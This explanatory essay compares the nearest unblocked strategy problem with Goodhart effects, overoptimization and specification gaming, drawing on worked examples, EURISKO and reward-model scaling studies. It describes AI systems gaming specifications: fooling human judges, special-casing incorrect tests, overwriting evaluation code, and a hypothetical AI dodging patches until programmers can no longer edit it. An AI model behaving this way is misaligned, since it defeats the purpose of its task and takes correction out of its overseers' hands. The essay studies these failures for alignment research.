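# How the nearest unblocked strategy problem differs from Goodhart effects and specification gaming

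## What do the four terms mean, and where did they come from?

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a predicted difficulty in designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Designers see a system heading for a bad behaviour and add a rule or penalty against it, and the system settles on a similar behaviour that the rule or penalty does not cover. The problem belongs to a family of failures in which a system scores well but does not do what its designers had in mind. Researchers describe other members of the family as overoptimization, Goodhart effects and specification gaming. The terms come from different fields, and people use them loosely. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, gave ambiguous terminology as one reason why researchers often understand such failures poorly.

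### Notation

All of these terms involve a gap between what people want and what they measure. The true value, V, is what the designers actually want, treated as a score over the possible options. Nobody ever writes V down in full. The proxy, U, is the score that stands in for it: the optimizer works to raise U, or someone selects among candidates by U. The letters follow Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, coined. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles. Manheim and Garrabrant write G for the goal and M for the metric, and mean much the same.)

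One example in the Arbital article is IBM, which decades ago paid its programmers per line of code. Useful software was V and the line count was U. Paying by the line weakened any connection between line count and productivity, because programmers could write a long program where a short one would do.

An optimizer can be a programmer, a company or a training algorithm. Its option space is the set of actions or plans it is able to find and choose from at a given time. This set can grow, for instance when a programmer learns a new trick or when engineers give an AI system more computing power. Optimization pressure is how hard the optimizer searches the option space for a high U. Taking the best of ten million candidates applies far more pressure than taking the best of ten.

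The amount of pressure matters because a search for high scores also favors options that were scored too high by mistake. Suppose an item at auction is worth $10 to everybody, and each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little. The bids are right on average, but the winner probably overbid. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the more options an optimizer considers, the larger the average error in the one it scores highest.

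A patch is a penalty, constraint or rule that designers add to exclude a bad behaviour they have seen or foreseen. For example, IBM's managers might have stopped counting blank lines. A round is one cycle in which the optimizer settles on a behaviour, the designers object, and they add a patch.

### Goodhart's law: from monetary policy to AI

The oldest of the ideas comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained part of this, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

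Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. The original version was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He compares it with the Lucas critique, a better-developed argument in economics that a change in policy changes the behaviour of the people the policy governs. Once a target exists, those people usually have a reason to adjust what they do to meet it. Goodhart adds that the authorities also like to show that they have hit the targets they set, and may overlook manipulation that lets them claim success.

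Most people know a different wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits it to Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is an anthropological comment on the audit of British universities. Strathern drew on Keith Hoskin, who had applied the idea to accountability a year earlier. The popular wording is broader than the original because it leaves out any mention of statistical regularities or central banks, so it applies to school league tables as well as money supply figures.

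Goodhart later applied the original wording to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes the formula. People who want a favorable prediction, such as applicants for credit, can now alter their own data at some cost, and they most heavily alter the items the formula weights most. If the statistician keeps using the same formula, its predictions will be too high.

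Researchers on AI use the law for a wider class of cases, including many in which nobody manipulates anything. Scott Garrabrant proposed a division into four types in December 2017, and the paper with David Manheim expanded it the following year, with public policy and machine learning in view as well as AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. Their four types, in the notation above, are these:

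- Regressional: choosing the option with the highest U also selects for whatever error U contains, so the option's V tends to be lower than its U suggests.
- Extremal: very high values of U occur in unusual conditions, where the relation between U and V that people observed in ordinary cases may no longer hold.
- Causal: someone intervenes to raise U in a way that breaks its link with V, as when an official who wants pupils to learn more simply raises their marks.
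- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, acts in a way that stops high U from going together with high V.

Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the types often occur together. The division is also not settled. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from March 2025, classifies the causes in a new way. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi address the more basic question of when optimizing a proxy harms the goal and when it remains useful. The four types are still a convenient vocabulary, and the adversarial one will matter most for the comparison with patching.

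### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing a fixed proxy past the point where the true value begins to fall. The proxy score can keep rising after that point, so you can't tell from the score alone that the true value is falling.

The history of the word "overoptimization" is less clear than that of Goodhart's law. In their opening lines, Manheim and Garrabrant use it to mean using a metric so much that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". That is slightly looser than the definition just given, because it also covers a proxy that has merely stopped helping. In machine learning, the word became associated with reward models, programs that learn from human judgements to score another system's outputs. The reading list in *Goodhart’s Law*, an article on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary developed, dates *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*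 to October 2022. A reward model is a clear example of U because it stands in for human approval and a developer can leave it unchanged while increasing the optimization pressure.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns through training to favour the actions that earn more of it. The reward is U. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

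In their main example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the block raises its bottom face, but so does turning it upside down. Flipping the block was easier than picking it up and placing it, so the arm flipped it, which made U high without producing the stack.

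A fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues say designers can easily miss one such condition. They use "specification" broadly, to cover the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment. It can also include human judgement. In another of their examples, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand earned approval by hovering between the object and the camera.

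The 2020 post dates from an earlier period of the field, when most examples came from games, simulated robots and other small systems. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind had called one of the safety problems in their simple test environments "reward gaming". Victoria Krakovna began a public list of cases in April 2018, under the name "specification gaming", and by April 2020 it held around 60. The post argued that designing good rewards deserves as much care as designing good learning algorithms. If researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can score highly on an Atari game, a loophole does no harm and even shows the algorithm's strength. It becomes a problem when they want the task itself done, such as stacking blocks. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the surprising move that helped DeepMind's Go program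 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and admit that they have no objective way to separate the bad surprises from the good ones.

Researchers now apply the term to language models. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers models that write special-case code to pass incorrect tests, or that overwrite the function meant to evaluate their code. Writers often call the same behaviour "reward hacking", but that phrase is looser. Some use it to mean exploiting a flawed training reward and others use it to mean cheating on a task, so it needs a definition wherever it appears.

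### The nearest unblocked strategy

The nearest unblocked strategy problem arises when designers patch a system to prevent a bad behaviour, and the system adopts a similar behaviour that serves the same criterion but that the patch does not block. This can happen again after each new patch.

Yudkowsky described the problem in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. The article is undated, but the idea was in circulation by April 2019, when Stuart Armstrong wrote on LessWrong about the "closest unblocked strategy" problem. Yudkowsky was writing about goal specification, or how to give an AI system a goal without disastrous side effects. Some very early proposals would have had AI systems aim at human happiness. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who try this and exclude the bad routes to happiness one at a time. When they penalize giving people heroin, the AI plans to give them cocaine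 instead. The example was meant to show why "just exclude X" is a poor answer to most alignment problems. Yudkowsky predicted this difficulty from an argument and an analogy with people who obey the letter of the law, not from anything AI systems had already done.

The nearest unblocked strategy problem was earlier called "nearest unblocked neighbor". An early summary under that name, preserved in LessWrong's revision history, describes the problem as a hypothetical source of "patch resistance", the tendency of a difficulty to survive attempts to patch it. "Neighbor" refers to closeness in the option space. The replacement behaviour is "not technically an X", in the words of the early definition, but it shares some of the features that made X undesirable.

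The story in the same early text is about a system that ranks its options by the criterion its programmers gave it. The system has no secret preference for what the programmers dislike, and it is not an "evil genie" trying to spite them. When a penalty moves the top option down the list, the next one may be very similar, because similar options are likely to share whatever made the first one rank highly.

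The table compares the terms on three points. It has separate rows for adversarial Goodhart effects and for the other three types, because only the adversarial type needs another party by definition.

| Term | What stays fixed | What changes over time | Is a second agent necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overoptimization | V and U | Optimization pressure increases | No |
| Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal | V and the definition of U | Optimization pressure increases, or someone intervenes to raise U | No |
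| Goodhart effects: adversarial | V and, in the simplest case, U | The other agent's behaviour, in response to the use of U | Yes, one with different goals |
| Specification gaming | V and the specification | Nothing need change; one episode is enough | No |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | V and the criterion that first favoured the forbidden behaviour | Designers add patches to U, and the option space usually grows | No opponent, but someone has to add the patches |

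## How does the nearest unblocked strategy problem work?

In Yudkowsky's account, the designers keep changing the score that the system works to raise, and the system keeps finding new options. The designers can test a patch only against the options the system has already found, but they go on relying on that patch after the system finds more.

### The cycle of patches

The Arbital article gives the proxy a subscript for the round. In round i the system has a score Uᵢ, and Xᵢ is the attainable option with the highest Uᵢ. "Attainable" means that the option is in the option space at the time. The designers look at Xᵢ and reject it because its V is low. They then write a penalty Pᵢ, meant to exclude Xᵢ and anything else that is bad in the same way, and add it to the score:

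Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

In the simplest case, Pᵢ is a large negative number for every option that fits the designers' description of the bad behaviour and zero for every other option. The new score therefore equals the old one for those other options, so whatever made Xᵢ attractive still counts in full for an option just outside the description.

Under the new score, Uᵢ₊₁, the system settles on a different optimum, Xᵢ*, which seems acceptable. Then the option space expands, and the best option becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which Yudkowsky expects to be very similar to Xᵢ, with only the smallest change needed to escape the penalty Pᵢ. The patch still works as it did before, and the optimum under Uᵢ₊₁ has changed only because the set of options has. The designers write another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁, and the cycle continues.

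The human-happiness example follows this pattern. The AI begins by organizing files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers improve it, it thinks of giving people heroin, so they subtract 100 points for doing that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs. It then plans research into a drug that isn't on the schedule. They write a broader rule against the AI forcibly drugging anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging, and then to pay people to do it. The programmers widen the rule again, taking care not to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. After they penalize persuasion, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to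 produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer edit it.

The programmers in this story are very lucky. They notice each plan before the AI carries it out, the AI does not deceive them, and it lets them change its score every time but the last. Yudkowsky allows that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept these properties and went on checking new kinds of plan with its users, but he advises against relying on that. An earlier version of the article on LessWrong adds that programmers able to keep such safeguards working would hardly have told an AI to maximize happiness. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that reasonable people would build such a system.

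### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the growing option space. Suppose the AI can have up to six options, scored below in arbitrary units, and each patch subtracts 100 from one option's U.

| Option | U before any patch | V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chores | 10 | 10 |
| Heroin | 60 | −100 |
| Cocaine | 55 | −90 |
| An unlisted drug | 54 | −90 |
| Paying people to give the drug | 50 | −95 |
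| Altering brains | 200 | −1000 |

If the first five options are all available from the start, heroin wins with 60. A patch lowers it to −40, and cocaine wins with 55. After the second patch, the unlisted drug wins with 54, and after the third, the option of paying people wins with 50. After the fourth, chores win with 10. So patching works here, and it takes one patch for each bad option that outscores the best acceptable one.

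After the first patch, the AI switches from heroin to cocaine instead of going straight back to chores, because it loses 5 points by switching to cocaine and would lose 50 by switching to chores.

Now suppose the AI starts with only chores and discovers the next four options one at a time, in the order of the table. The designers write the same four patches but see quite different results after each one.

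| Patch on | Next choice if all five options are there from the start | Next choice if options arrive one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heroin | Cocaine (V = −90) | Chores (V = 10) |
| Cocaine | The unlisted drug (V = −90) | Chores (V = 10) |
| The unlisted drug | Paying people (V = −95) | Chores (V = 10) |
| Paying people | Chores (V = 10) | Chores (V = 10) |

The designers have good reason to doubt the method if all five options are present from the start, because they see three of their four patches lead to another bad choice. If the options appear one at a time, they see all four patches succeed. The Arbital article describes a more general version of this problem. Short-term incentives in AI development reward getting today's system to show no visible problems, but such a system may still not be safe after large gains in capability.

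Then the AI discovers that it can alter brains, for a U of 200. The usual patch would lower this to 100, which is still ten times the score of chores. A second identical patch would lower it to 0 and make chores the best option again, if the AI still accepted patches. A fixed penalty that is large enough to deter the AI from using drugs may be much too small for an option nobody anticipated. An outright ban avoids this problem but, like a penalty, covers only the options that fit its wording.

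Designers can shorten the process by writing broader patches. A single penalty on giving people drugs would cover heroin, cocaine and the unlisted drug, and the AI would move directly to paying people. The designers would then need two patches for the first five options, but they would also have to define "giving people drugs" in a way that excludes hospital treatment.

### Three preconditions

Yudkowsky does not argue that every patch fails. The Arbital article gives three conditions under which designers should expect the problem.

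First, the system searches for options, and its search keeps the criterion that favoured the forbidden behaviour. The main case is a consequentialist, an agent that chooses actions for their consequences. If designers block an action X that leads to the agent's goal, the agent still has that goal, and a similar action X′ may also lead to it. By contrast, if a program answers customers from a fixed list of replies and its owners delete a rude one, the program won't look for another rude reply, because it wasn't using rudeness to achieve anything.

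The second condition is a rich domain, one in which designers can't be sure they have described every relevant option near X. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich. If its designers wanted to rule out play in the center square, they could check all nine squares and confirm that no other is equivalent, because the center lies on four possible lines of three, a corner on three and a side square on two. In the real world, someone who rules out heroin is very likely to find some other chemical or trick that is mostly equivalent to it. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and that its known mechanics don't let them easily rule out particular events.

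The third condition is that the AI has no exact definition of value for the domain. Yudkowsky contrasts this with chess. Human players can't identify every winning move, but a chess program can have an exact definition of which final positions count as a win, so its goal doesn't need an endless series of patches.

The chess example needs two qualifications, one of which is in the same article. A very early chess program might not be good at working back from wins to moves, and might throw its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbade that, it might well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. The program's definition of a win is exact, but it chooses moves by some cruder score, which is the proxy.

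The other qualification is that the exact definition of a win protects designers only while the AI's options stay inside the ideal game. Another Alignment Forum entry calls this ideal game "logical chess", a universe that contains only the board and two players and has the rules of chess as its laws of physics. Two people playing across a table have many other ways to win. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions switching pieces while the opponent looks away, drugging the opponent, and several kinds of bribe. If a rule banned bribing opponents with a promise to let them win future games, a player could still offer candy.

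Designers could try to address the third condition by telling the AI to pursue the goal but not in any weird, low-value way. This would exclude all the bad options at once if the AI already had the full concept of "low-value", but that concept is much more complicated than the instruction sounds to a person. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the word "poisonous", which seems simple even though the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape. "Low-value" is far more complicated. If the AI lacks the concept, a handful of labeled examples probably won't supply it, and each expansion of the option space will reach places that the examples did not cover.

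That argument depends on value being as complicated as Yudkowsky thinks it is. It also leaves room for a solution, since an AI with a complete account of value would not have this problem. According to LessWrong, people who call a problem "patch-resistant" mean that it resists patches given the current state of the art.

The conditions can also hold when nobody writes a patch. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, credit the idea to a 2015 text by Yudkowsky and apply it to constraints that an AI system learns in training. Their example is a system that has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. Its learned idea of honesty differs slightly from the human one. If it can think of a wide range of new ways to make money, some will probably meet its standard of honesty but not ours.

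In this version, the problem arises largely because the search is so broad. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system considers 100,000 dishonest ways to make money and that its idea of honesty correctly rejects 99.9% of them. The remaining hundred get through, and they will rank above the honest ones if dishonesty is more profitable. This version still has a strong criterion and an imperfect constraint, but the gap is there from the start and one search is enough to find it, so there is no cycle in which designers patch the system, feel reassured, and then have to patch it again.

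### What does "nearest" measure?

A patched AI picks the highest-scoring strategy still available, whether or not it resembles the banned one. The name "nearest unblocked strategy" suggests that the AI looks for a strategy close to the banned one, but closeness does not raise the score. Stuart Armstrong comes near to saying that the AI seeks closeness when he writes, in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, that a patched AI will often be "motivated" to choose a strategy as close as possible to the banned one.

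Armstrong, like Yudkowsky, argues only that behaviours similar to a high-scoring one are likely to score well too. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid blue and then red, and eventually they are writing rules about black vases with cloisonné enamel. The robot gains from rushing, not from breaking vases, so a ban on breaking white vases takes away very little of that gain. Armstrong would rather have the robot learn the general rule from these patches.

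Treating each option as a place on a map, with its U as the height of the ground, helps show when the best remaining option will be a close one. If the ground forms a single smooth dome and the designers fence off the area around the summit, the highest open ground lies along the fence, because a straight walk toward the summit from anywhere farther out reaches the fence without going downhill. The substitute then only just escapes the patch. The highest spot along the fence still need not be the one closest to the summit, because the ground may fall away more slowly in some directions than in others.

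But if there are two hills and the top of the first is fenced off, the highest open ground may be the summit of the second, a long way away.

Optimization researchers who study such cases treat a solution's rank separately from its similarity to the optimum. *Diverse M-Best Solutions by Dynamic Programming* (Haubold, Uhlmann et al., 2018) defines the second-best solution as the best one that differs from the optimum in at least one element. This requirement is very weak, so people who want alternatives that differ in more elements, which the field calls "diverse", have to ask for them separately.

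There is evidence that the extra requirement is often necessary. In shortest-path problems based on straight-line distances, *Sample-Cluster-Select* (2025) found that the 100,000 best routes sometimes lacked diversity and contained too few locally optimal routes (ones that small changes can't improve) to fill the set the researchers wanted. A long journey has many possible small detours that change it very little, so in problems of this kind the next best option is usually close to the best one.

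In other problems, two options can have almost the same U but differ greatly in something U leaves out. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a solver chooses a point inside a triangle and scores it only by its first coordinate. The best point is (100, 1). The point (99, 100) scores just 1% less, but it is at a different corner of the triangle, about 99 units away, and its second coordinate is a hundred times larger. A narrow ban on (100, 1) would still not make the distant corner the solver's next choice, because points just beside (100, 1) score higher than 99.

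In the same paper's model of a small electricity network, supplying all the power from the first generator costs exactly the same as supplying it all from the second. If each generator had to run at full output or not at all, an operator banned from using the first would switch to the second, and the two plans would share no running generator. Energy system planners deliberately look for such alternatives. For instance, *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) maps designs for importing fuels and chemicals made with electricity. These designs cost slightly more than the cheapest one and have a different structure. Some of the methods that Viens and colleagues survey resemble patching, because they use "no-good cuts", which exclude a solution the solver has already found so that it will return another.

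"Nearest" is best understood as a prediction that the next best option will resemble the blocked one. How reliable that prediction is depends on the problem. It is reliable when a behaviour scores well because of many features and the patch covers only one or two of them. For example, replacing heroin with cocaine changes the drug but keeps nearly everything that produced the "happiness". The prediction is also reliable when the system searches by making small changes to what it already does, because it will then find close variants first. It is unreliable when there are several unrelated ways to score well.

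Two strategies are similar in the relevant sense if they share whatever earned the score. Breaking a blue vase and breaking a white one are similar, despite the difference in color, because the robot breaks both by rushing. If the next best option has nothing relevant in common with the banned one, the designers may still have a serious problem, but it isn't a nearest unblocked strategy problem as defined.

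By this standard, the last step of the happiness story is a doubtful case. Opiates inside the brain resemble heroin, so in one way they are a close substitute. But in the worked example, altering brains has a U of 200 against heroin's 60, so the AI would have switched to it even without a patch. The AI chooses cocaine, by contrast, only when something has removed heroin from first place. The growth of the option space explains the final disaster by itself. The patches explain why the AI moved from one drug to the next, and may also explain why the programmers felt safe enough to keep making the AI more capable.

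### EURISKO and the naval wargame

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a real example from the early 1980s, EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat at Stanford University. EURISKO won a naval wargame tournament, then won again the next year after the organizers changed the rules. The commenter described this as an AI finding a nearby unblocked strategy several times. Lenat's own account only partly supports that description.

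The game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player has a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic ships. Its rules filled more than a hundred pages. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) explains that the program started from a conventional fleet, altered it, and simulated battles between the variants. It compared winners with losers and turned the differences into rules of thumb, which guided further changes. The game's designers had made their own mathematical model and believed that about 20 enormous ships were best, and most players brought something similar. EURISKO's fleet for 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of one huge gun.

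The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary opponents could not hit. If the battle went badly, Lenat could leave this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect start again. The final opponent did a few calculations and surrendered. Afterwards the directors prohibited repairs, which made the tiny ship almost useless.

Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes two more tactics that led to rule changes. Fighters normally needed a carrier to reach the battle, but EURISKO's had just enough equipment to make the journey alone, and they discarded it once under way. The rules also required each fleet to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders. EURISKO's fleet used warships for this, so that a damaged ship at the front could swap places with a fresh one. For 1982, the directors banned the self-transporting fighters and slowed the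 swaps.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes Lenat as saying that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament. That left little time to respond, and in the first year it would have been too little for the program to find a winning fleet.

The fleet that won in 1982 was close to the opposite of its predecessor on two of the main design choices, because most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. It still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. Lenat says that general knowledge about how to search carried over, including a rule that the right choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. In 1981 this rule had favoured agility slightly above the minimum and 96 ships out of a permitted 100. In 1982 it quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, which played a key role in the new fleet.

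If nearness means similarity between the fleets, EURISKO is mostly an example of a next best strategy that was far away. One tactic that exploited a loophole in the new rules fits the idea better. A damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the agility of the whole fleet. The year before, a damaged ship had got out of the way by changing places with a tender. Both tactics get the damaged ship out of the way, but Lenat does not present one as a replacement for the other, so the connection is only a plausible reading.

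Lenat also reports that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In Yudkowsky's scheme, by contrast, a patch lowers only the scores of the options it covers. The tournament's rules interacted, so a change meant to stop one design could make another stronger. Patching can fail in this way even if the option space never grows, because the patch itself moves a harmless option to the top of the ranking.

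EURISKO also had Lenat's help. About every 12 hours of running time, he went through its results, threw out rules that seemed wrong and rewarded the ones that seemed good. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong post, argues that Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using EURISKO as a tool for tedious simulations. A person working with a program is still an optimizer, so the case is still relevant to what happens when organizers patch a complicated set of rules, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI system would do unaided.

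The fleets also succeeded from Lenat's point of view, since he wanted to win and they won. The directors objected, but they could change only the rules, not EURISKO's goal. They eventually stopped relying on rule changes. Lenat told Johnson that they threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he did not compete again.

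## How does it differ from overoptimizing a proxy?

The tournament directors who faced EURISKO kept changing the rules, and so did the programmers in Yudkowsky's happiness story. In overoptimization, the proxy U stays fixed while the optimizer searches harder for a high score on it. Past some point the true value V may fall, depending on how U differs from V.

### Noise in the proxy

In the regressional type of Goodhart effect, the proxy U is the true goal V plus random error. Suppose that across candidates, V and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variation in U then comes from V, so a candidate with a U of 4 has an expected V of 2.

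The best of ten candidates by U will have a U of about 2.2 and a V of about 1.1 on average. The best of 1,000 will average about 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search roughly doubles the gap between U and V, but it also roughly doubles V. Anyone who takes U at face value will be more disappointed as the search grows, but should still pick the candidate with the highest U.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because every inexact measure produces it. The effect by itself isn't overoptimization as defined here, since V never begins to fall.

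### A limit on what is possible

V can fall if very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, as in the extremal type. Garrabrant's example starts from a normal distribution in which U and V tend to rise together, then cuts it off so that only the points inside a circle are possible. The table below uses a circle of radius 5 centered on zero, a variance of 1 for both U and V, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. (I.e. the numbers are invented, but the shape of the example is Garrabrant's.)

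| Candidates compared | Typical highest U | Average V at that U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 5 | 0 |

The highest U in the circle is at its far right edge, where U is 5 and V is 0. Close to that edge, the highest possible V falls quickly, from 3 when U is 4 to about 1 when U is 4.9. Someone who tried this proxy on 10, then 1,000, then 10,000 candidates would see V improve every time and get no warning of the decline. The correlation of 0.8 describes ordinary candidates, not those near the edge.

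Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal effects. Sometimes people fit too simple a formula, such as a straight line through a relation that only looks straight over the range they observed. In other cases, the relation changes beyond some point. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relation between measured wind speed and wind damage changes in a storm.

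### Goodhart's Curse

Noise can also make V fall without any such limit if some options are much noisier than others. The optimizer's curse is the decision-analysis counterpart of the auction winner's tendency to overbid. The highest estimate is probably too high, and the actions with the least certain estimates are the most likely to rank highest. Yudkowsky combined this with Goodhart's law to get Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of an optimizer that maximizes U to choose options where U exceeds V.

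Yudkowsky's example has ten options. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation (a typical error) of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, with a standard deviation of 100. Yudkowsky says only that a bad option is likely to have the highest estimate, but the probability is easy to calculate if the errors are normally distributed.

The best of the five good options will score about 12.3. Each bad option has a 0.63 probability of scoring lower, because 12.3 is about a third of a standard deviation above −20. The probability that all five score lower is 0.63⁵, or about 0.10. So the optimizer picks a bad option about 90% of the time, and the average V of its choice is about −17, compared with −5 for choosing at random.

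With one option of each kind, the bad one would be chosen 38% of the time. With two of each, a bad one would be chosen 61% of the time. More optimization pressure therefore makes the outcome worse almost from the start, even though every estimate is unbiased.

Someone who knew how noisy each estimate was could correct for this by treating a score of 100 from a very noisy source as weak evidence. But people also have to estimate the noise, and a wide enough search will find options whose noise they have underestimated.

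Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. In the first example above, where the noise is equal and normal, maximizing U remains the best policy. Yudkowsky also points out that the option with the highest V can have a fairly good U even when the option with the highest U has a terrible V. For example, an AI that maximized smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which have no value. An AI that maximized real human happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though only a minute fraction of the possible number.

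### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Researchers had often seen overoptimization in language models but had rarely measured it, because human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and its scores served as V. The researchers used it to label which answer in each pair was better, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

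The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model itself to earn higher scores.

To put a number on the pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. That is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. They defined a distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gain in V over the original model followed these formulas:

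- Best-of-n: V = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a measures how fast V rises at first, and b measures how fast the gains diminish.

The best-of-n formula expands to ad − bd². V peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), where the slope, a − 2bd, is zero. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, V peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1).

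Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so V started to fall later. The size of the language model mattered less than they had expected. Models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although two sizes are limited evidence.

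They also matched the formulas to the Goodhart types. They attributed the amount by which a falls below the slope of the proxy score to regressional effects. They attributed b mostly to extremal effects, which arise as the answers become less like those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. They did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as these.

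The experiment deliberately uses a gold model as a stand-in for people, so these curves leave out any difference between the model's judgements and what people want.

### What later work confirms and revises

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3-generation models. Later work supports the curves' early rise better than a universal decline.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, to study how the achievable gain depends on the KL budget, K, and the number of comparisons, M, in the proxy's training data. The paper proves that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K) in a simplified model with normally distributed values.

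While K is smaller than log M, the gain grows as √K, which is the distance d. This matches the rising part of the earlier curves. Once K passes log M, moving further from the original model can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the choice.

In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain closely followed the predicted curve. This growth is very slow, since making 500 times as many comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. For their smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They tested best-of-n and a mathematical idealization of reinforcement learning but did not train a model, so they did not test the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning.

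Researchers have revised their account of the falling part more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When n is small, this depends mostly on the average scores of the two groups, but when n is large, it depends on the spread of the scores, because the group with more spread produces the more extreme scores.

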